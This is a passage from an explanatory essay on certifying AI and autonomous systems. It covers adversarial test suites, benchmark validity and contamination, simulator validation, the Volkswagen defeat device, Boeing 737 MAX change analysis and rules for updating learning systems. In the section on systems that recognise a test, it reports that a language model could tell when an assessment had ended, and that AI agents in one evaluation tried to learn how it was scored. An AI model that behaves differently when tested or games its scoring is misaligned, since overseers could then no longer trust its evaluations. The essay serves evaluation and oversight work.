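An authority could publish a fixed suite of attacks that every applicant must withstand. As with novel conditions, publishing the tests would let applicants prepare, and keeping them fixed would make results comparable. The suite would also stop manufacturers from leaving well-known weaknesses in place. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources compared with creating it, so requiring at least this seems reasonable.

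The same finding is the main argument against relying on the suite. If a fixed attack is easy to block, passing the test shows mainly that the manufacturer has seen the attack, as it did for the retrained KataGo. Publishing an attack before manufacturers have fixed the weakness may also help real opponents, but keeping it secret would leave other manufacturers unprepared.

A larger suite might eventually work. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks could fully protect a Go program, but in their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Search methods that need less computing could help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which doesn't have to train an attacking program before it can find situations where another program plays badly.

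A public test suite for defence systems is still at the planning stage. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research organisation fortiss, proposes adversarial testing for 2026–2027 and an open robustness benchmark for 2027–2029.

In the meantime, an authority could use a published suite as an entry requirement, then pay independent teams to develop new attacks against the exact version it is assessing. The pass mark would specify the teams' budget. Suppose the authority had allowed attackers 10 per cent of the computing used to train the Go program that went through nine rounds. The program would have failed at 512 visits, because one attacker won 81 per cent of games using less than 5 per cent of that computing. At 4,096 visits, the same type of attack won only 4 per cent. The authority would therefore have to test the program with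 the amount of search it will use in service, as with the memory settings in ARC-AGI-3.

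## How the benchmark itself is validated

Even if a delivery drone passes every test, with and without jamming, the authority still has to know whether a bad drone would have failed the same tests. Engineers compare a pressure gauge with other gauges and with known pressures before they trust it, and an authority can check a benchmark in much the same way.

### Does the score measure the stated property?

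Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. One check, borrowed from psychology, is to compare the test's results with those of other tests. Two tests of the same property should rank systems in a similar order, while tests of different properties should agree less.

Suppose a laboratory ranks five drones on a new test of landing in gusts, on an established gust test, and on a test of recognising landing pads in photographs.

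| Drone | New gust test | Established gust test | Pad recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If *d* is the difference between a drone's two ranks and *n* is the number of drones, it is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

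The squared rank differences between the two gust tests add up to 14, so their correlation is only 0.3. The differences between the new gust test and the pad recognition test add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The new gust test therefore seems to measure mostly how well a drone recognises the pad. Perhaps the testers scored each landing by its distance from the centre of the pad, which favours drones with good cameras. Five drones are too few to be sure, though, because two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely about 4 per cent of the time.

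Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the results of 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, had an average correlation with reasoning tests that was 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

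Two benchmarks also tended to produce similar rankings when an AI model judged the answers on both. Sharing this scoring method predicted similarity better than covering the same subject did. If a drone authority's video-scored tests all agree, whatever they are supposed to measure, it should suspect that the shared scoring method is part of the reason.

Desai and colleagues point out that many safety concepts may have several parts, so a low correlation between two tests of the same concept doesn't prove that either test is bad. For example, one gust test might reward holding position while another rewards quick recovery. In that case, the authority should name and score the two abilities separately.

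A test may also cover too little of the property. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mathematics exam written for people without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

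### Do repeated runs and laboratories agree?

Suppose three laboratories each test the same drone twice, with 1,000 landings in each run.

| Laboratory | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| North | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| East | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| South | 95.2% | 95.6% |

If the true success rate is 98 per cent, the measured rate in each run has a standard deviation of √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. Two runs would differ by more than 1.2 points by chance only about one time in twenty. Results from the same laboratory agree within that margin, but South's are about 2.6 points below the others'. If the pass mark is a measured rate of 97 per cent, the drone's approval depends on which laboratory tests it.

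More runs at South would only confirm South's figure. The laboratories need to exchange a reference drone and compare their equipment. They might find, for instance, that South's lamps flicker.

Desai and colleagues checked their model rankings against HELM, an earlier large collection of benchmark results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others. They attribute the low figure to differences in answer format, because only HELM had shown the models worked examples. Only three models appeared in both collections, so swapping two adjacent models in one ranking would lower a correlation from 1 to 0.5. The comparison can therefore reveal a serious mismatch but can't measure agreement precisely.

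A second example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation leaves out 16 of them because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems, and Anthropic tested one of its models on 489. These omissions probably affect scores little. Other changes to the setup can affect them more, as they did for ARC-AGI-3. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its software and raised its usage limits in February 2026.

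Even a single laboratory needs to repeat its runs. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran each AI agent on 50 unpublished physics problems, once with web access and once without. One agent, GLM 5.3, solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. The gap was partly due to a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which spoiled later answers. The researchers warn that results from a single run are uncertain. The linked problems add to this uncertainty because they aren't independent tests.

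### Do systems with planted faults fail?

Consistent results are of little use if the benchmark passes bad systems. Testers can check for this by deliberately damaging copies of a drone and running them through the benchmark. They should also test undamaged copies to confirm that these pass, because a benchmark that failed every drone would also fail all the damaged ones.

| Version | Copies | Copies that fail the benchmark |
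|---|---|---|
| Camera mounted a few degrees off | 20 | 20 |
| Height readings half a second late | 20 | 19 |
| Parcel weight underestimated | 20 | 7 |
| No planted fault | 20 | 1 |

The benchmark catches 46 of the 60 faulty copies, or 77 per cent, but only 35 per cent of those that underestimate the parcel's weight, probably because too few test landings combine a heavy parcel with a gust. After adding more such landings, the testers should plant different faults, because they will have adjusted the benchmark to catch the first set.

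If 59 randomly chosen faulty versions all failed, the authority could claim that the benchmark catches at least 95 per cent of such faults. The claim would cover only the kinds of fault that the engineers thought to plant.

The fault should match what the benchmark claims to measure. Kalaitzidis argues that a capability benchmark has failed if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it. In a test of adaptation, the faulty copy can be the drone whose memory the testers wipe after each delivery, and that drone should fail the test.

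### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark can also fail good systems if its answer key contains errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs and the key is wrong for 30 of them. A drone that identified every photograph correctly would score 97 per cent. If the pass mark is 98 per cent, a drone can pass only by giving at least ten of the key's wrong answers.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If 2 per cent of the key is wrong and a system gets 20 per cent of questions wrong, the key causes about one in eleven of the system's apparent mistakes. If the system gets only 1 per cent wrong, the key causes about two in three.

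Chandra and colleagues first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the physicists who had written the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right, and the agent's final score with web access was 49 out of 50. An automated check also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers accepted more than one answer for them.

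For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers re-examined six physics benchmarks. On the three sets drawn from public exercises, faults in the questions, answer keys or grading accounted for 148 of the 152 apparent model errors they examined. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

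After the review, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. The first score covers 202 questions, of which the model got about 96 right, and the second covers the 116 that remained, of which it got about 91 right. The score rose because the model had got most of the removed questions wrong. Removing them was fair if they were flawed, but the higher score doesn't show that the model solved more problems.

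On four of the six benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. This can reveal correct answers that the grader rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted, which are the more dangerous errors in certification. An authority should also have experts re-mark a random sample of passes. If they found no false passes in a sample of 299, then under the zero-failure rule the authority could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the false-pass rate is below 1 per cent.

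### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In each SWE-bench Verified problem, an AI model must repair a fault in a real program, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers looking at each one. OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

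OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the hidden tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so working repairs failed. Others checked for features that were also missing from the description.

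About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, have these flaws. If all of them were impossible to solve, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure progress. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent.

Some of the problems had also appeared in the models' training data. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that score improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

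OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers identified 200 broken tasks and a separate team of engineers identified 249, so the count depends on who reviews the tasks.

The best models had scored 80.3 per cent on these tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have passed some because the tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs. This was the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the AI-assisted review. Submitting deliberately incomplete repairs before the benchmark was released could have exposed many of these tests.

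An authority can look for leaks by writing new test items to the same specification. Suppose a drone's vision system scores 90 per cent on 1,000 published photographs of landing pads and 78 per cent on 1,000 new ones. Sampling alone would give that difference a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so chance does not explain the 12-point drop. But the new photographs may also be harder. If an older system, trained before the first set was published, drops by 3 points, the leak probably accounts for about 9 points of the newer system's drop.

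### Do scores predict outcomes in service?

An authority cares most about whether drones with better scores later have fewer failures. Suppose it has approved twenty drone types that all scored at least 99 per cent. It groups them by score and counts each group's failures over the next year.

| Benchmark score | Deliveries | Failures | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% to 99.4% | 2 million | 60 | 3.0 |
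| 99.5% or more | 2 million | 54 | 2.7 |

The groups differ by six failures, but the standard deviation of that difference is √(60 + 54), or about 11. These results give no reason to prefer a drone that scored 99.8 per cent to one that scored 99.1. If the second group had failed only 20 times, the difference would have been 40, about four and a half times its standard deviation, and the score would have been a useful guide.

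Neither result would show whether the pass mark keeps bad drones out, because drones that fail never enter service. To find out, the authority could fly some rejected drones over an empty range under realistic conditions. It should also compare drones on similar routes, since a manufacturer may send its best drones to the windiest places.

Researchers rarely have such evidence for AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmark papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

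| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

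A comparison with a more realistic setting is weaker evidence than a record of failures in service, so even the 31.2 per cent overstates how many papers checked their predictions. Judging the papers was also partly subjective. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures are approximate, but more careful reviewing seems very unlikely to turn 16 per cent into a majority.

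*EvalSafetyGap* describes a parallel review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which identified nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor incentives and the risk that developers will game the tests. A research team can publish a benchmark without solving these problems, but developers have a stronger reason to exploit them when an authority makes the benchmark a condition of approval.

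### How far to trust a simulator

Much of the testing for a delivery drone has to take place in simulation, so the simulator needs its own validation. Testers can fly a real landing, record the wind and the parcel's weight, and reproduce those conditions in the simulator. The figures below give the drone's distance from the centre of the pad, averaged over many invented landings.

| Condition | Real landing | Simulated landing |
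|---|---|---|
| Still air | 12 cm | 10 cm |
| Light wind | 18 cm | 17 cm |
| Strong, steady wind | 25 cm | 22 cm |
| Gusts, light parcel | 34 cm | 30 cm |
| Gusts, heavy parcel | 71 cm | 38 cm |

The simulator is wrong by 8.6 centimetres on average, but three quarters of the total error comes from heavy parcels in gusts. If the limit is 50 centimetres, the drone passes in simulation and fails in reality. Comparing rankings would not reveal the problem, because the conditions rank in the same order in both columns.

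The authority could accept the simulator for the first four conditions and require real flights for the fifth. The comparison between simulated and real flights should use flights that engineers did not use to adjust the simulator, because a simulator tends to match the flights it was adjusted to fit. The testers need to repeat the comparison after any change to the simulator or the drone that could affect the results.

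MazraehKhatiri calls this difference between simulated and physical behaviour the "reality gap" and treats it as a basic limit on testing by simulation. His search for harder tests starts from a recorded flight, so engineers can compare the first simulation with a physical result. If the two agree closely, the simulations of the harder tests are more credible, but engineers still have to fly a few of those tests to find out whether the agreement holds.

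Regulators ask for similar evidence. The UN has credibility criteria for virtual tools, and the European Union's 2022 rules for automated driving require an assessment of the simulator itself. The manufacturer has to address what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces physical data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions in question. The simulator in the table could meet these requirements for light parcels without providing acceptable evidence about heavy ones.

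### The Volkswagen case

Car regulators have long relied on a physical simulator, a set of rollers on which a car drives a fixed cycle in the laboratory. In the United States, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars that met the emissions limits on the rollers but exceeded them on the road.

The researchers who exposed this were not looking for fraud. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, requested tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. It wanted to show European legislators that low emissions of nitrogen oxides were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The centre won the work, which Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put at about $69,000.

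*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars, identified only by letters, between March and May 2013. The researchers checked that none had a fault code, then fitted portable instruments and drove the cars on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a state laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

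| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in hills |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers, even though its engine was already warm for the road tests, which should normally have reduced emissions. The laboratory results were repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.006 grams per kilometre for car A and 0.002 for car B, so more runs of the official cycle would not have revealed the higher road emissions.

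An easy road test might also have missed the problem. Car B emitted six times the limit on average over nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set at 120 kilometres per hour. Car C's results in the hills show that a large gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating, since ordinary controls can work badly in conditions that the official cycle leaves out.

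The report, dated 15 May 2014, limited its conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. Neither manufacturers' routine tests of cars in use nor the government's spot checks had indicated a problem.

Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's regulators tested repaired cars and still found high emissions. They and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulators that the cars contained a "defeat device". DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* explains that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for certification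 tests.

The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes what followed. The agency issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, alleging that some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. A week later it announced that it would screen for defeat devices as part of its compliance checks. In November Volkswagen told the agency that its larger diesel engines had contained a defeat device since 2009.

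In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says that the company had also lied and obstructed justice to further the scheme. The researchers' road tests had cost less than a fifty-thousandth of that $4.3 billion.

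### Systems that recognise a test

People at Volkswagen wrote software that made cars behave differently during the official emissions test. A trained AI model might also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it to. An inspector can't look for a second group of settings, as in the cars, because the model might produce both behaviors with the same weights.

The models that reproduced repairs from SWE-bench Verified had recognised particular problems, but they didn't necessarily know they were being tested. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studied whether a language model can tell when it is being tested. The model received unreliable clues about whether an assessment had ended. It put the probability that the assessment was over at 0.07 while the assessment was still running and 0.74 afterwards. When the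 clues contained no information, the figures were 0.14 and 0.49.

The clues therefore helped, but the model also seems to have guessed from how much time had passed. Singh had given the model a hostile goal, so the experiment shows that it could recognise the change but doesn't show that an ordinary model would try to exploit it. However, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that AI agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how the evaluation was scored.

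An authority can check whether a system behaves differently when tested by comparing announced tests with ordinary operation in matched conditions. Suppose a drone fails 5 of 500 announced test landings and 20 of 500 ordinary ones with similar wind, parcels and pads. If its true failure rate were the same in both, a difference at least this large would occur about four times in 1,000. The authority would then need to find out whether the drone detected the tests or the matching missed a difference in conditions, such as dirtier camera lenses in service.

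If the drone fails equally often in test flights and ordinary flights, the authority has better evidence that the test represents ordinary use, provided the drone could not tell that the ordinary flights were also being observed. That evidence covers only the period the authority observed. Singh proved that a finite assessment cannot by itself limit what a system may do after certification.

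## Approving a system that changes after the test

A certificate covers the version that was tested, but a drone on sale today may run different software next month. The developer may issue a new version, changes that the authority approved in advance may take effect, or the drone may change its own software.

### When the developer issues a new version

Engineers use change-impact analysis to find out what a change could affect. They list every part they have altered, trace which parts use its outputs or supply its inputs, and reassess everything the trace reaches. In regression testing, they repeat earlier tests to check that whatever worked before still works.

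The parts that supply the inputs are easy to overlook because nobody has changed them. Suppose a delivery drone's height sensor reports 0.3 seconds late. When the drone descends at 1 metre per second, it is 30 centimetres lower than the reading. If a new version lets it descend at 3 metres per second, the error grows to 90 centimetres. The sensor is the same, but the evidence that it was good enough came from slower descents.

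With hand-written code, the trace also shows which tests engineers can skip. It is less useful for this with a retrained neural network, because any of the network's outputs may have changed. Engineers can still use the trace outside the network. If the network supplies only the position of the landing pad, they can concentrate on retesting the functions that use that position.

The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system and wants the methods to be "sufficient and proportional" to the revision. Its roadmap doesn't explain how to judge whether they are. This matters because drones keep flying with known faults while a fix waits for approval.

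### What nobody reassessed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of incomplete change-impact analysis, although its flight software did not learn. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

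The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator, explains how MCAS worked. In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed it down again five seconds later.

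Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airliners rarely make, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, test pilots later found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

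That change made the pilots' reaction time much more important. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international panel set up by the FAA, describes Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds. The original limit would have stopped it after about two seconds whatever the pilots did, while the new limit let it run for more than nine.

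Boeing recorded in July 2015 that a reaction time of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* says that Boeing reached the same conclusion in a revised hazard assessment after the 2016 change but did not submit the assessment to the FAA.

Boeing did recheck part of its safety assessment, but other evidence did not keep up with the new design.

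| Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Severity of an unwanted activation | Boeing rechecked it in a simulator and kept the classification "major" |
| A faulty sensor and the alerts it would set off | Boeing did not simulate them |
| Certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not update them to describe the low-speed function |
| The sensors that measured the wing's angle | The review of changes left them out because they were the same as before |
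| Recovery with the stabiliser in the wrong position | The test assumed movement at 0.2 degrees per second, though MCAS could move it at 0.27 |

In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. In a real sensor failure, pilots would also face a shaking control column and warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the pilots on the accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

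The sensors were left out because the American rule for changed aircraft covers only the change and the areas it affects. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time but didn't affect the sensors. An earlier military version used two sensors and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed extending the rule to areas that affect a change. It also recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

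The two sides disagree about how much the FAA knew. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed regulators of the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff had watched flight tests of the new version. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports the inspector general's finding that flight-test staff knew about the extra power but key certification engineers did not. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, up from 28 of 87 in 2013.

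On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. On both flights, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The international panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft. In its draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". Stricter enforcement of the same rule might therefore not have been enough. Listing the values that each piece of evidence depended on would probably have helped. If the hazard assessment had listed the 0.6-degree limit this way, changing the limit to 2.5 degrees would have reopened the whole assessment, including the part about the sensors.

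The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team of aircraft safety and flight-test experts that the agency brought in for the redesign. HSToday reports that the FAA also kept the compliance decisions for the design changes instead of delegating them to Boeing. It required Boeing to document how the changes affected the trim system as a whole and the aircraft's safe operation. The FAA completed the recertification in November 2020.

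### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-based medical device seek approval for future changes along with the device. Congress gave this arrangement a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the permitted changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely impact.

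Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when an intensive care patient is deteriorating, and it expects to retrain the software on new records to reduce false alarms. A simplified plan, with invented limits, might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain to reduce false alarms, with the same inputs and the same intended use |
| Data | Test on patients from five hospitals, none of whom appear in the training data |
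| Retraining | Change the network's weights but not its structure |
| Acceptance limits | At least 90 per cent of deteriorating patients detected, at 95 per cent confidence, and at least 10 per cent fewer false alarms |
| Release | Tell hospitals what has changed, monitor the results and keep the old version available |
| Impact assessment | Check whether fewer alarms would delay treatment for patients with rare conditions |

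Under the plan, the company can release a retrained version without another submission to the FDA only if it meets every limit. A version that also predicted deterioration fifteen minutes ahead would need a new submission however well it performed, because the plan doesn't include that function.

The impact assessment has to consider the changes together as well as separately, because two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. One update might make the software wait longer before sounding an alarm, and another might make it average the patient's readings over a longer period. Each might delay the alarm by an acceptable amount, but the combined delay could be too long.

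Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe, was an early device with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In the main study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and experts judged 237 of the scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. For this type of device, the FDA requires a protocol that defines how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also include the tests and acceptance criteria for changes within its scope.

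Even a good clinical study may be too small to check a minor update. Three unsuccessful scans in 240 is a rate of 1.25 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An update that doubled the rate of unsuccessful scans could easily produce a similar result. Manufacturers can test more cheaply on stored images, but such tests don't show how a nurse would respond to new instructions.

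Manufacturers normally keep the results of updates made under a plan in their own quality records. This saves the FDA from reviewing every version, but it means outsiders can't easily judge whether the plans work. The guidance allows plans to include automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, provided the manufacturer declares them. It therefore allows more learning in service than EASA does.

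### The European Union's version

The European Union's AI Act also allows for planned changes to high-risk AI systems. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

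This resembles the FDA's approach, but the authority may have less control. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no regulator needs to approve the planned changes beforehand. The Act also doesn't set a numerical limit on how much performance may change. A provider could describe its planned changes so broadly that hardly any later change would require a new assessment, and an authority might notice only after something went wrong.

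The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Suppose a drone wrongly rejects faded landing pads and learns only from completed landings. It then gets no new examples of successful landings on faded pads, so it keeps rejecting them. To correct this, people could review a random sample of the rejected pads and add the correct labels to the training data.

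These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Aircraft and road vehicles fall mainly under their own safety rules, so any similar requirements for a delivery drone would come through EASA's rules.

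### An acceptance rule, and how small losses add up

An authority could, for example, approve drone updates in advance but require the manufacturer to fly the approved version and each new one through the same 100,000 simulated landings. The manufacturer could release an update only if it showed, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate had risen by no more than 5 per 10,000.

Suppose the approved version fails 200 landings and the update fails 210. They fail 150 of the same landings, so 50 failures belong only to the old version and 60 only to the new one. Let *b* be the number of landings that only the new version fails, *c* the number that only the old version fails, and *n* the total. The upper limit on the increase is approximately:

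[(*b* − *c*) + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c*)] ÷ *n*

This gives (10 + 17.3) ÷ 100,000, or about 2.7 per 10,000, and the update passes. If the two versions had been tested on different landings, the limit would have been about 4.3 per 10,000, because chance differences between the landings would have added to the uncertainty.

The rule must also specify which earlier version the manufacturer compares each update with. If every monthly update raises the true failure rate by two per 10,000 landings, and the manufacturer compares it with the previous month's version, each comparison covers an increase of only two, even though the rate rises by 24 per 10,000 over a year.

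| Version | Failures per 10,000 | Increase since previous version | Increase since approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Update 2 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Update 6 | 32 | 2 | 12 |
| Update 12 | 44 | 2 | 24 |

With the same margin of error as before, the upper limit on each month's increase is about 3.7, so all twelve updates would typically pass. After a year the drone fails more than twice as often as the approved version. If the manufacturer compares every update with the approved version instead, the second update has an upper limit of at least 5.7 and fails.

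The manufacturer should therefore keep a working copy of the approved version, because its old score would not be comparable if the simulated landings changed. The manufacturer should also compare each update with the version it replaces. Otherwise, if a year of improvements had cut failures to 10 per 10,000 landings, a bad update could raise them to 22 and still pass the comparison with the approved version.

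The limits have to apply to each important condition as well as to the average. If an update improves landings in calm air but makes them worse in gusts, the authority could reject it or allow it only in calm weather. The second option follows from a proposal by Bakirtzis and colleagues that authorities keep revising the list of permitted uses and contexts.

American medical device law includes a partial safeguard against drift. Manufacturers often get a new device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one altered later under the plan.

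Aircraft designs can drift for decades. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX fifty years later by amending the same type certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effects. The process also lacked criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety improvements. A fixed baseline would have solved only part of this problem, because a 1967 airliner is too low a standard for a new one.

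### When the system changes itself

By the early 1960s, engineers were flying aircraft that adjusted their own controls. One was the third X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. The control surfaces had almost no effect in very thin air but a strong effect lower down, so the aircraft's controller kept adjusting its gain, which is how strongly it responds to an error. The controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then reduced it.

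On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance interfered with the X-15's controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off his heading near the top of the flight, and the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a dive, but the adaptive controller had started a sustained oscillation. With the control surfaces already moving as fast as they could, the controller did not reduce its gain enough as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up and Adams was killed.

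The controller was only one of several causes, but the accident illustrates how little a record without failures may show. This was the aircraft's 65th flight, and none of the earlier 64 had included a spin at that speed. Even if all 64 counted as independent tests without a failure, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 4.6 per cent.

NASA tried again in the 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network kept adapting in flight. Engineers simulated damage by locking one of the tail surfaces in place. With adaptation switched on, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but pilots tended to set off rolling oscillations when correcting its movements. NASA later flew three adaptive controllers of different complexity on an F/A-18, partly because a simpler controller is easier to verify. The F-15 results suggest that an authority should score each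 kind of movement separately, since adaptation improved pitch but made roll harder to control.

Proposals for certifying such controllers usually include stability, meaning that errors stay within limits, and convergence, meaning that the system settles on a good answer quickly enough. The two can conflict. Suppose a drone estimates its parcel's weight and removes a fraction *g* of the remaining error at each update. If its measurements are *d* updates old, the error *e* changes as follows:

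*e*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ − *g* × *e*ₖ₋d

| *g* | Updates to cut the error below 1%, without delay | Longest delay before the error grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 update |
| 0.4 | 10 | 3 updates |
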